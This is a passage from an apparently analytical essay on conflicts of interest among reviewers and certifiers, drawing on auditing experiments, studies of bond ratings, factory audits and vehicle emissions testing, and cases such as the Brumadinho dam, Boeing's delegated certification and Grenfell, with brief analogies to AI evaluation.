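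The experiment can't show how often a biased score changes the outcome of a case. Each side in a trial can call its own expert and question the other side's, much as a contractor can challenge a determination before a dispute board. An AI evaluation usually has no opposing expert.

### When someone else chooses the auditor

Accounting researchers have also built small markets in the laboratory, with participants playing managers, auditors and investors. The experimenter knows the facts and can see when an auditor misreports them.

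*Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?* (Mayhew and Pike, 2004) used such a market to compare rules about who hires and fires the auditor. When investors had that power instead of managers, auditors violated their independence less often. The result supports giving the choice to people who rely on the report. But the investors in the experiment wanted to know the truth, and people who rely on a report don't always. In a construction contract, the employer relies on the Engineer's determination but would gain from one that is harsh on the contractor. In Moore and colleagues' second experiment, the valuations by buyers' agents were at least as far from the experts' valuation as those by sellers' agents, but in the opposite direction.

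Having a neutral third party hire the auditor may avoid this problem. In *Realigning Auditors' Accountability*, Hurley, Mayhew and Obermire (2019) had an independent party hire auditors at random and told the auditors that they were working on the investors' behalf. Audit quality was significantly higher than when managers did the hiring, even though accurate auditors were no more likely to get work. It rose further when the third party took past accuracy into account, which fits the argument from the economic models that random assignment needs some reward for accuracy. But the first comparison changed both who hired the auditor and whom the auditor was told to serve, so it can't separate the two effects.

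*Does regulator designation of auditors improve independence?* reports an experiment with 81 working auditors in eastern China, in which auditors were more independent when a regulator appointed them. Together with the Gujarat experiment, these studies make a good case that reports improve when the reviewed company doesn't choose its reviewer. They are less useful for predicting what happens when only a handful of firms can do the work, because there are then few reviewers to assign at random.

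### Rotation in the laboratory

Dopuch, King and Schwartz (2001), in *An Experimental Investigation of Retention and Rotation Requirements*, compared four sets of rules, which required managers to change auditors after a time, to keep an auditor for a time, to do both, or to do neither. Requiring managers to keep an auditor might help because they can't then dismiss the auditor for an honest report. Auditors were less willing to issue biased reports under the two sets of rules that required managers to change auditors than under the two that didn't.

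When the rules allowed it, many managers kept the same auditor for several periods, and those auditors reported more favourably. The long relationships also had a benefit, because managers in them made larger investments. Rotation therefore had a drawback even in a simple market where a new auditor didn't have to spend months learning the client's business.

A 2015 experiment reached a less favourable conclusion about rotation, which made auditors less sceptical, according to a University of Illinois summary (2015). Accounting Today's *Study questions impact of audit firm rotation on auditor skepticism* reports that 226 US college students made choices like those of auditors and managers without knowing that the experiment was about auditing. According to IFAC, the international accountants' federation, an auditor did best with a cheap audit if the manager reported cautiously, and with an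 expensive one if the manager didn't. Managers gained from aggressive reporting only if the auditor chose the cheap audit.

The two experiments don't necessarily conflict, because Dopuch and colleagues measured whether auditors would issue a biased report, while the later experiment measured how hard auditors chose to check. Rotation could make a reviewer more willing to report a problem but less likely to look for one. In AI evaluation, where finding a hidden problem can take weeks of testing, the second effect could matter more.

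Both experiments used simplified roles, and neither included a firm that wants to keep a client after its staff rotate. Gujarat's old system had a three-year limit and still produced many false reports. This shows that severe bias can occur despite rotation when the client picks the next reviewer, but it doesn't show what effect rotation had, because there was no comparison group without the limit.

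### What disclosure and codes of conduct can do

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that professionals often don't know when they are favouring a client. Their moral seduction theory holds that people can be unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. A code forbidding such favouritism, backed by a large enough penalty, might work if reviewers always knew when they were breaking it. The agents in the valuation experiments were partly aware of their bias. Those in the second experiment rated it 4.6 on average, on a scale from 0 to 10, but still couldn't correct for it.

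The evidence from Gujarat doesn't contradict this. Many of the auditors there must have known that their figures were false, because sincere misreadings of an instrument wouldn't put most plants just below the limit. Inspections and penalties are suited to deliberate false reporting, but much less to sincere bias.

Disclosure doesn't correct the reviewer's judgment either, so the reader has to guess how large the bias is and correct for it. The agents themselves misjudged its size badly, and a reader who sees only the report has less information than they did. Cain's doctoral dissertation on disclosure describes many other shortcomings. Disclosure is more useful when someone can act on it by refusing an appointment, asking for a second opinion or removing the reviewer, as courts can do with arbitrators.

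Professional codes have a similar weakness. Moore and colleagues quote the American Medical Association's rule that doctors must never put their own financial interests above their patients' welfare. They remark that the rule, taken literally, would require doctors to work for free. FIDIC's requirement that the Engineer act "neutrally" is less extreme, but it also depends on people setting aside an influence they may not notice.

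A code can do more if it bans the arrangement that creates the conflict. India's 2025 rules forbid environmental auditors to audit their own work, hold a financial interest in the project or accept gifts from the plant. Both the auditor and everyone else can tell whether such a rule has been broken without having to judge the auditor's impartiality.

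## Studies of who pays and how long the reviewer stays

Observational studies follow working reviewers whose arrangements differ for reasons outside the researcher's control. They can cover far more reviews than an experiment, in one case 28 million, and the clients and fees are real. The main problem is that clients often choose their reviewers. If factories that pay for their own audits get cleaner reports, payment may have made the auditors more lenient, or well-run factories may have been more willing to pay. The better studies avoid this problem by comparing the same bond, factory or car under two arrangements.

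### When bond issuers began to pay

In 1970, the rating agency Moody's began charging companies to rate their bonds. Its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974, when it also switched to charging issuers. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's.

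Ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. The increase lowered a bond's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

Since both agencies rated every bond in the comparison, a stronger economy or more creditworthy issuers should have raised both agencies' ratings. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a higher rating. A general relaxation of S&P's standards in 1974 for some other reason, such as a wish to match Moody's, wouldn't explain that pattern.

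It is harder to tell which ratings were right. S&P's earlier ratings may have been too low, because investors have interests too. A fund that wants to buy a bond gains if a poor rating lowers its price. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises research in which participants' ratings leaned towards the paying investor's position, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors. The switch to issuer payment may therefore have replaced one bias with another.

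Later defaults partly show whether ratings were accurate. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies. But they didn't default less often, and investors paid less for their bonds than the ratings would suggest. Both findings are evidence against the possibility that sounder companies simply stayed longer because they liked their ratings.

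### When factories pay for their own audits

Clothing, toy and electronics brands use outside auditors to check that their suppliers follow rules on child labour, working hours and safety. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company conducted all of them between 2004 and 2009. The brand paid for some audits, and the factory or an agent with similar interests paid for others.

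The auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit, and about 0.6 (8%) fewer when the factory or agent paid. Short and colleagues compared each factory with itself over time, so the difference can't be explained by permanently well-run factories being more likely to pay. The brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. According to the researchers' interviews, the brands didn't base the choice of payer on a factory's violations or rate of improvement. A factory might still have improved at about the time it began paying, for reasons the data don't capture.

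The effect is much smaller than the one in Gujarat, where plants both chose and paid their auditors. Here the factories mostly paid without choosing. If that explains the difference, who chooses the auditor matters more than who pays. But the two studies also measured different things. The Gujarat researchers compared audits with independent readings, whereas Short and colleagues could only compare one audit with another, and the audits that brands paid for may also have missed a great deal. Short and colleagues mention a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012, weeks before a fire killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked emergency exits.

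The make-up of the audit team mattered about as much as who paid for the audit. Mixed teams of men and women recorded 7% more violations than all-male teams, and each extra training course taken by the best-trained member added about 0.14 violations. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before recorded 4% fewer violations. The researchers controlled for the number of earlier audits, because factories tend to improve from one audit to the next, which could make any returning auditor look lenient.

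### Competition for customers who want to pass

A driver whose car fails an emissions test has to pay for repairs that mostly benefit other people. Many drivers would rather have a certificate than an accurate test, and in many places they can choose which private garage does the testing.

*An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market* (Hubbard, 1998) examined whether this led Californian garages to help cars pass. State officials also tested about 2,500 randomly chosen cars a year at the roadside, with no consequences for the drivers. According to a later summary of the findings in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2001), inspectors at private garages cut the failure rate from about 40% to about 20%. Some owners may have had their cars fixed before a planned test, which could account for part of the difference.

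Garages can earn money by repairing the cars they fail, which could lead them to fail too many, but failing cars also loses them inspection customers. Drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. In the long run, failing one more car a month cost a garage an average of about $47 a month in inspection profits.

Chain stores such as Sears failed more cars than independent garages did, and failure rates rose with the number of inspectors a business employed. Hubbard attributes this to inspectors in larger organisations gaining less personally from a returning customer. These results are useful field evidence for firewalls.

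New York State fixed the price of a car test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million of these tests from 2007 to 2010. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles of a station raised a car's chance of passing there by about 0.09 percentage points, after they allowed for the car's age, model, mileage and neighbourhood. About 7% of cars failed, so each additional rival turned roughly one failure in 80 into a pass.

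Bennett and colleagues looked for evidence that competition itself raised pass rates where stations were close together, since those areas might also have had better-kept cars or mechanics who learned from each other. Stations that tested only their own fleets, such as those of police departments and utilities, didn't pass more cars when other stations were nearby. The increase appeared in cars built before 2001, whose results were easier to manipulate, but not in newer ones. Stations in their first year, which had customers to win, responded most strongly to rivals.

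The effect was far larger in Chile. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) used more than 15 million tests of cars at least ten years old. The government decides how many firms can test cars in each area, and it added competitors in 13 local markets, mainly because the number of cars had grown. The paper compared results for the same car at the same station before and after a rival arrived. The overall pass rate at existing stations rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for emissions alone rose from about 90% to 95%, which halved the share of cars rejected for emissions.

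| Place | Who sets the price | Can stations sell repairs? | Change in competition | Rise in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Each station | Yes | At least one rival in the same small postal area | 1.8 points |
| New York | The state | Yes | One more rival within 0.2 miles | About 0.09 points |
| Chile | Bids in a government tender | No | A new rival in the local market | Nearly 10 points |

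These results are compatible because most of the Chilean increase came when a monopoly gained its first competitor, and later arrivals added little. Garages in California and New York already had many rivals, so one more could change little. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which has many stations, they found almost no effect there either. A study that compares five competitors with six could therefore find almost no effect even if all of them were lenient.

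Cars that failed at monopoly stations were 10 points more likely to pass the following year, which suggests that they had real faults and that their owners fixed them. This makes it less likely that competitors raised pass rates by correcting unfair failures. Fine-particle pollution also rose by about 20% in areas that gained a competitor, although that estimate is imprecise and the increase fades after two years. The main weakness is the small number of markets. The estimated rise in pass rates is also smaller if the calculation leaves out each station's long-term trend.

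### Fixed prices and other business

New York garages that test cars also sell repairs, much as accounting firms that audit companies also sell consulting. Bennett and colleagues cite an estimate that servicing and repairing one 2006 Jeep costs more than $2,200 a year. The test fee is trivial by comparison, and a garage that fails the Jeep risks losing all of that work. Short and colleagues likewise cite research by Pierce and Toffel in which auditors were laxer when they could sell their clients other services.

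Chile bars its vehicle inspection stations from repairing cars, selling parts, engaging in any other business or advertising, and they charge a price fixed in advance by the tender. They still became more lenient when drivers gained a choice of station. Pass rates began to rise about six months before the new rival opened, perhaps because stations wanted to become known for easy tests. The fixed price and the ban on other business weren't enough to prevent this while drivers could take their next test elsewhere.

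Barahona and colleagues propose giving each area to a single operator, which would compete for the contract but not for individual drivers. Alternatively, the government could keep several stations and assign each driver to one. Both ideas work by preventing the person under review from choosing the reviewer. A monopoly reviewer would still depend on the client's choice if the client could replace it the next year.

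More competition among rating agencies has also been associated with higher credit ratings. Bennett and colleagues cite a study by Becker and Milbourn in which bond ratings rose after a third agency entered the market. Economic models in which issuers shop for ratings predict the same result.

### Changing the person who leads the audit

Most of the evidence on rotation comes from audits of company accounts. A senior accountant, the engagement partner, leads each audit. Since the post-Enron reforms, US rules have required the partner to leave a client after five years and stay away for another five. The rules let the audit firm stay, so partner rotation addresses friendships and stale habits more than the firm's need for the client's business.

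Compulsory changes of audit partner are easier to study than voluntary ones because they follow a fixed schedule, whereas a client might make a voluntary change to get rid of a strict partner. In *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang used Chinese data on audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors make to a company's draft accounts. They found better audits in the years immediately before and after a compulsory change. The new partner may notice problems the old one had stopped seeing, and the old partner may be more careful in the final year because a colleague will soon take over the files.

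Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, found much smaller effects in the United States. On average, audit quality didn't decline over a partner's five years, and it hardly improved when a new partner arrived. They used confidential data from the audit regulator on more than 3,300 clients of six large firms from 2008 to 2014, including 3,852 partner changes. They compared each client with itself over time so that differences between companies wouldn't distort the result. The sample was large enough to detect quite small changes in their main accounting measure.

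New partners were less familiar with the client, so audit hours jumped in their first year and fell later. Fees dropped at first and then climbed. At large clients, the next partner often seems to have shadowed the old one before taking over. Gipper and colleagues think this extra effort made up for the lost knowledge. The only quality measure that changed was the announcement of restatements, or corrections to published accounts. These were more common in a partner's first two years, possibly because new partners were finding old errors.

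CPA Practice Advisor (2020) reports on two other US studies that found little or no benefit from a new partner's fresh perspective. One also found some evidence that quality fell under a new partner. The worry about lost knowledge is therefore reasonable, even if the average loss seems to be small.

Gipper and colleagues also list earlier studies of compulsory partner changes, some of which found that audit quality rose, some that it fell and some that it stayed the same. The findings may differ partly because researchers measured different things. For example, corrections to draft accounts can reveal care that doesn't show in the published accounts. American auditors also face frequent lawsuits and yearly inspections, which may keep them careful whoever leads the audit. A five-year limit also gives partners less time to grow close to a client than they would have in fifteen years. The US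 results suggest that quality holds up for five years, but they don't show whether it would hold up without a limit.

Replacing reviewers at different times may bring in someone new without losing everything the old team knew. *Staggered Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality* examines audits signed by two partners. Staggered replacement was associated with more corrections to draft accounts, fewer restatements and fewer sanctions than replacing both partners at once. The pattern also held when compulsory rotation had produced the staggering, which makes it less likely that the result only reflects well-organised firms choosing to stagger their changes.

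A partner who expects to return has less reason to behave independently. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* reports that partners who returned to former clients after the compulsory break tended to treat them more favourably. The old partner was also more likely to return if the client had faced larger corrections just before the break ended. These clients appear to have been escaping a strict replacement, although the break itself followed the rules.

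### Changing the audit firm

Replacing the whole firm removes the old firm's interest in the account, but it also removes most of what the auditors knew about the client. Gipper and colleagues found both effects in 431 such changes. New firms, looking at the client afresh, were more likely to report serious weaknesses in its internal controls, the checks meant to prevent errors and fraud. But the regulator was also more likely to find faults in the new firms' audits, apparently because the auditors were less familiar with the client.

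New firms charged much less at first and worked far more hours. They recovered most of that cost over the following years, which gave them a reason to keep the client. A short compulsory term would give them less time to recover it and might lead them to charge more at the start.

Most of the companies behind these figures chose to change auditors. Some may have been in financial trouble or had a dispute over their accounts, and either could lead to more reported weaknesses and a harder audit. Replacing several senior members of the audit team within the same firm had similar but smaller effects, which is some evidence that the change itself matters.

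Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms periodically since 1975, and EU rules have set a basic limit of ten years since 2016. Under such laws, a company can't keep a friendly auditor indefinitely, and changing auditors no longer suggests that it has something to hide, but the company still chooses the next auditor.

### When someone inspects the reviewer

The US audit regulator inspects a selection of each large firm's audits every year. In Gipper and colleagues' data, partners were more likely to leave a client early, with no retirement, promotion or similar event to explain it, after the regulator found fault with the audit. The link was stronger for severe findings, while findings from the firms' internal inspections had no such effect. The regulator's inspections therefore seem to have consequences for individual partners that internal inspections don't, although a partner's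 early departure doesn't show whether the next audit was better.

Frequent inspection didn't prevent leniency in vehicle testing. New York's authorities carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of test stations in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109 others. Chile monitors stations more closely. State agents make unannounced weekly visits, and the ministry regularly rotates them so that they don't become too friendly with the operators. Most stations also send their test data to the ministry as they work. Pass rates still jumped when competitors arrived.

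One reason may be that the agents check that machines work and that the station is clean and properly signposted, but follow a car through the whole test only in some cases. In Gujarat, by contrast, the back-checkers repeated the auditors' measurements. Weekly visits can be quite unlikely to expose any particular false result. Barahona and colleagues add that when every station is lenient, no station's pass rate stands out.

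A stricter standard doesn't solve this either. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the limits took effect.

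## Cases from dams, aircraft and building control

After a disaster, investigators can seize emails and question people under oath, so they can often trace how a client's wishes reached the reviewer. Surveys and test records seldom show this. But investigators look only at cases where something has gone badly wrong, so their inquiries can't show how often reviewers give in to pressure. Suppose pressure from clients sways reviewers on one certificate in 100, and one in 50 of those certificates precedes a collapse. Out of 5,000 certificates, an inquiry would examine one and find pressure behind it. Investigators would learn nothing about the other 49 compromised certificates, or about the reviewers who came under the same pressure and resisted.

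### The Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding waste from an iron ore mine collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil. The mud killed 270 people, or 272 counting two unborn children. The mining company Vale owned the dam. Four months before the collapse, the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection group, had declared the dam stable.

Mine owners in Brazil must file a declaration of stability for each dam twice a year and must stop operating any dam that lacks one (Último Segundo, *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho*, 2026). The owner hires and pays the outside firm that signs the declaration. The 2021 *Relatório Final* by investigators at Brazil's Comptroller General (CGU) points out that the mining agency also used the declarations to decide which dams to inspect first. A false declaration therefore made a government inspector less likely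 to come and find the problem.

Vale chose which firms to hire. For the declaration of June 2018, it replaced Tractebel, another engineering company, with TÜV SÜD. It also picked TÜV SÜD over Potamos, TÜV SÜD's partner in an earlier study, for further work on the dam. TÜV SÜD says companies change auditors all the time, that Potamos had asked for too much money, and that Potamos agreed to the arrangement.

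The dispute is about the dam's safety factor, which is the ratio of the forces that hold it up to the forces that push it towards collapse. At 1.0 the two are in balance. TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated a factor of 1.6 for normal conditions, in which water drains freely through the waste. That was above the required 1.5, and the investigators did not question it. The engineers also calculated a factor of 1.09 for liquefaction, in which wet waste suddenly loses its strength and flows like a liquid, assuming the water was trapped inside. If they had overestimated the strength of the waste by a tenth, the true factor was about 0.99.

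Brazil's technical standard set no minimum safety factor for liquefaction and left the auditor to choose one. According to the CGU investigators, the usual minimum was 1.3, both internationally and in TÜV SÜD's own practice. The engineers adopted 1.05, so the dam passed.

The engineers cited a 2015 academic article to support the lower minimum of 1.05. A geologist told the police that the article compares two ways of calculating stability and sets no minimum. An engineer from Potamos testified that he had looked for a precedent for 1.05 and found none anywhere in the world. He said he then phoned the TÜV SÜD engineer who had signed the declarations and was told that the dam would not have passed without the lower figure. TÜV SÜD disputes his account. The investigators concluded that the engineers had first decided to certify the dam and then looked for a justification, though they acknowledged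 that much of their evidence was circumstantial.

CGU's *Nota Técnica nº 2449/2024* (2024), which reviews TÜV SÜD's request to reconsider the case, contains the company's best argument. The company argues that engineers who wanted to fake a result could have reused the previous auditors' estimates of the waste's strength, which would have given a safety factor above 1.3 without an unusual minimum. The investigators accepted that TÜV SÜD had calculated more cautiously than its predecessors. But engineers who would never falsify a calculation might still have wanted the dam to pass, and the minimum was the only number the rules let them choose. An inquiry commissioned by Vale found that some certifying firms had obtained declarations by assuming the waste was stronger than it was, and some by lowering the minimum.

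#### The other contracts

TÜV SÜD had more to lose than the fee for the declaration. BBC's *Brazil dam* (July 2019) reports that the company had €4 million in contracts with Vale at and around the site, or about R$17 million at the time. The subsidiary's entire revenue for 2019 was R$18.2 million. The contracts were a large share of its work, though the comparison is rough because they may have covered several years and the collapse may have reduced the subsidiary's revenue that year.

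In an email from May 2018, a TÜV SÜD employee wrote that Vale was ready to use another of the firm's contracts as "black mail". A colleague asked whether Vale would bring in a new company each time the dam failed a check, until Vale got the answer it wanted. TÜV SÜD says these were technical discussions that the investigators took out of context. But claimants in a German lawsuit say that staff warned of losing Vale's contracts if TÜV SÜD refused to certify the dam, according to TNOnline's *Tribunal de Munique realiza audiências em processo contra TÜV SÜD*.

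The contracts created a second conflict. One of them, signed in December 2017, required TÜV SÜD to assess liquefaction at the dam and propose remedies, so it was certifying a dam that it was also helping to repair. On 11 June 2018, two days before the first declaration, the installation of deep drains went wrong. Neither company told the mining agency. TÜV SÜD says the problem was over within three days and did not affect the dam's stability.

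TÜV SÜD also gave Vale 17 safety recommendations, which it cites as proof of its rigour. By its own account, Vale failed to carry out many of them. An auditor has little leverage over repairs after signing. The investigators thought TÜV SÜD should have withheld the declaration until Vale had done the work.

The company denied a conflict, saying that its auditing and consulting departments were independent of each other. The CGU investigators rejected this, partly because the emails showed staff discussing the other contract while they were deciding on the declaration. Separating departments doesn't make auditors independent if they know what the rest of the firm stands to lose.

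#### Where the cases stand

In November 2023, Brazil's Comptroller General fined TÜV SÜD's subsidiary R$18,210.51, less than $4,000. Investigators had proposed fines of R$364,210 for the subsidiary and R$22.4 million for a German sister company, but government lawyers found no substantial evidence against the sister company, and the minister dropped it from the case. Officials at the Comptroller General's office explained that the fine falls to 0.1% of a year's revenue if no aggravating or mitigating factors apply. The fine was suspended when TÜV SÜD asked for reconsideration.

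Vale's penalties were much larger. CGU's *Nota Técnica nº 2894/2022* (2022) gives Vale's fine as R$86.3 million. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice later upheld the fine unanimously, according to Brasil de Fato. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2022), accused Vale of manipulating dam safety audits since 2016. Vale settled that case in 2023 for $55.9 million.

Criminal hearings against Vale, TÜV SÜD and former executives began in Brazil in February 2026, with 76 sessions planned up to May 2027, as Diario de Pernambuco's *Justiça inicia audiências sobre rompimento de barragem em Brumadinho* (2026) reports. Three TÜV SÜD engineers have asked the Superior Court of Justice to end the prosecution. They argue, according to Estado de Minas' *Brumadinho* (2026), that a later expert report on what triggered the collapse does not fit the original charges. Prosecutors reply that the charges concern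 false declarations and a failure to act, whatever the trigger was.

In Munich, prosecutors have been investigating a German TÜV SÜD manager since 2019 and have not brought charges. They expect to finish by early 2027, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse*. The time limit runs out in January 2029, according to *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*, a statement by ECCHR, a human rights group that supports the complainants.

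A civil court in the same city is hearing claims of more than €600 million from two municipalities and 1,456 survivors and relatives. It began questioning TÜV SÜD engineers on 2 December 2026 and should decide in 2027. According to Folhapress' *Ação civil na Alemanha contra empresa ligada a Brumadinho tem novas audiências* (2026), a court-appointed expert will assess whether a safety factor of 1.09 was enough. TÜV SÜD denies liability, saying that the dam was stable when it signed the stability declaration and that a government inspection two months before the collapse raised no concerns.

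TÜV SÜD could therefore still pay heavily for the declaration, and a court has barred it from issuing new ones in Brazil. But in 2018 it faced an immediate threat of losing Vale's work, while most of the penalties are still undecided almost eight years later. In the economic models' incentive condition, such a distant and uncertain loss does little to offset the value of keeping the client.

### Boeing employees who work for the regulator

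TÜV SÜD's firewall was informal, and no regulator supervised it. Boeing's firewall is a much better test because Congress and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) have both tried to strengthen it.

The FAA decides whether an aircraft is safe to fly, but has never had enough engineers to check every part itself. Since 2009, Boeing has held an Organization Designation Authorization, which lets selected employees do some of this work for the FAA. These employees, called unit members, review test plans and results, decide whether a design meets the rules, and inspect finished aircraft. Boeing pays their salaries, and many also do ordinary engineering work for the company. When they act for the FAA, they are supposed to decide as the FAA would. At the time of the 737 MAX crashes, an FAA office with just over 40 staff supervised about 1,500 unit members.

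The crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. The US House transport committee's investigation, published in September 2020, described a 2013 Boeing memo in which staff warned that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training. They proposed describing it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. They first checked with a Boeing employee who represented the FAA, and he agreed.

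The committee also obtained a November 2016 Boeing survey. Of the employees who represented the FAA, 39% said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it. Like the surveys of adjudication users, this one counted people rather than incidents, and it doesn't show how often anyone gave in. The 29% may be the more serious figure, since the FAA depends on these employees to report pressure it can't see.

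In August 2020, the FAA alleged that managers at Boeing's South Carolina factory had also pressed unit members to hurry inspections of 787 aircraft, and that some unit members reported to managers outside the approved structure. Boeing settled this and other cases in February 2021 for $6.6 million.

#### The 2020 law

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires the FAA to approve each new unit member at a large aircraft manufacturer, so the company no longer controls selection alone. The act also gives unit members FAA advisers they can consult directly. It prohibits supervisors from interfering with unit members' decisions, including through threats, harassment, or assigning duties that conflict with the certification work.

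These rules go further than most firewalls because a regulator can fine a company for breaching them. But, like the no-consent rule in FIDIC's contracts, they leave the payer with other influence. Boeing still pays and promotes its unit members, and can lay them off.

The Act also created an expert panel, which conducted more than 250 interviews and reported in February 2024 with 27 findings and 53 recommendations. By then, Boeing had reorganised the management of its certification unit. The panel found that this had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings used to decide whom to lay off first. It also found that senior managers and other employees had very different views of the company's safety culture.

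In an earlier and much smaller FAA survey, from 2021, about a third of 32 unit members reported similar problems, such as pressure or difficulty in being open with the regulator. Comparing this with the 39% from 2016 doesn't show whether much had changed, because the samples and questions differed, and with 32 people the true share could easily be 20% or 50%.

Later evidence on the law's effect is mixed. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee outside the certification unit had pressed a unit member to approve a 737 MAX that the member had found noncompliant, so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. If the allegation is right, the law did not prevent the pressure. But the unit member had made an adverse finding and the FAA learned of the incident, which is how the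 safeguards are supposed to work.

The FAA nevertheless continued to delegate, and in 2025 it renewed Boeing's authorization for three years. It had taken back the final sign-off of new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and of 787s in 2022, but in September 2025 it began sharing this work with Boeing in alternate weeks. This lets the FAA compare its own inspections with Boeing's and look closer if Boeing's inspectors find markedly fewer faults.

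Despite these failures, delegation has coincided with a good safety record. American companies have certified some of their own work for decades, and no US airline had a crash with a large number of deaths in the almost sixteen years before January 2025. Pilots, airlines, accident investigators and the FAA's own engineers all contributed to that record, so it can't show how well the firewall worked. It does suggest that employees can do much of the certification work competently when many other people are checking the same aircraft.

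I would put more weight on the panel's finding about pay and layoffs than on any of the percentages.

### Choosing a building inspector in England

Boeing's unit members can't easily find another employer to certify for, and Boeing can't take its aircraft to a rival regulator. English developers, however, could choose who checked their buildings. Councils once had a near monopoly on checking whether buildings met the rules on structure and fire safety, but the Building Act 1984 let developers use private firms, called approved inspectors, instead. The rules barred an approved inspector from having a financial interest in the building but did not count the inspection fee as one. Councils charged fees to cover their costs, so they also lost income when a developer went elsewhere.

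On 14 June 2017, a fire spread up the recently fitted cladding of Grenfell Tower in London and killed 72 people. The government asked Dame Judith Hackitt, an engineer and former head of the national safety regulator, to review the building rules. Her final report, in May 2018, described a "race to the bottom" in the industry, which she blamed on ignorance of the rules, indifference, unclear responsibilities and weak enforcement. She also recommended that developers of high-risk buildings no longer be allowed to choose their own regulator.

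Grenfell is a poor example of the effects of private competition, however, because the council's own inspectors approved the work. The council also owned the tower, which is a different conflict of interest. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found that the inspectors had not properly examined the design or the choice of materials. The surveyor responsible testified that he had at one point been handling about 130 projects. An inspector with that workload may miss a dangerous panel regardless of who pays the fee.

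The inquiry's evidence on commercial pressure came mainly from elsewhere. The National House Building Council (NHBC), the largest private inspector, also sells warranties to housebuilders. The inquiry found that the NHBC had been unwilling to upset these customers by revealing how widely they were using combustible insulation on tall buildings. It concluded that a system in which commercial interests conflict with inspection can't serve the public well. The councils' national body was publicly owned but still wanted to please its customers, and the inquiry criticised it for accommodating manufacturers whose products it certified.

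The government had already stopped developers from choosing who checks the tallest buildings. Since October 2023, a national Building Safety Regulator has checked all new residential buildings of at least 18 metres or seven storeys. Private firms can still compete to check smaller ones, but since 2024 the firms and individual inspectors have had to register with the regulator and follow its conduct rules. The inquiry recommended that an independent panel consider whether anyone with a commercial interest should do this work at all. The government accepted this recommendation in February 2025 and asked Hackitt to chair the panel. In January 2026, it moved the regulator from the Health and Safety Executive to a separate body.

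Under the new system, the regulator was supposed to decide applications for new tall buildings within 12 weeks, but many took several times as long. Developers blamed a shortage of staff and the regulator blamed incomplete applications, which could both be true. Developers can no longer choose their inspector, which removes the pressure to be lenient but also much of the pressure to be quick. It is too early to tell whether the buildings are safer, and it will be hard to separate the effect of removing that choice from the effect of the tighter standards introduced at the same time.

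### Germany's checking engineers

For decades, Germany has required a second engineer to check the structural calculations for larger or more complex buildings. Each of the 16 states has its own building law, but most follow a model regulation that describes two kinds of reviewer. A *Prüfingenieur* (checking engineer) works on behalf of the building authority, while a *Prüfsachverständiger* (checking expert) does much the same work for the client. Both need state recognition, which requires long experience, and neither may check a structure they helped design.

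The states therefore differ in who appoints the reviewer:

| State | Who appoints the reviewer |
|---|---|
| Lower Saxony | The building authority |
| Bavaria | The authority for a checking engineer, the client for a checking expert |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | The client, for many ordinary buildings |

The client pays either way. The model regulation bases the fee on the building's value and the difficulty of its structure, and forbids discounts. A client in Bavaria can choose a checking expert but can't ask two of them to compete on price. A central office there calculates the bills.

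The fixed fee protects the time available for the check, but a client who appoints the expert can still keep choosing one who raises few objections. Chile's vehicle testing stations became more lenient when drivers gained a choice of station, even though prices were fixed. On that evidence, Lower Saxony's arrangement should resist pressure better than North Rhine-Westphalia's. But many of these engineers also run design offices and may hope for other work from the same clients, whoever appoints them.

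This prediction comes from other fields, since there appears to be no published comparison of errors or collapses under the two arrangements. Such a comparison would be hard to make because collapses are rare and the states also differ in their buildings and in how much they ask reviewers to check.

The best-known German failure happened in January 2006, when the roof of an ice rink in Bad Reichenhall, Bavaria, collapsed under snow and killed 15 people. Investigators found no checked calculation for the roof. The case supports having a second engineer but provides little evidence about who should appoint one, because any of the German arrangements would have provided a second engineer if the people responsible had used it.

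### Assigned certifiers in New South Wales

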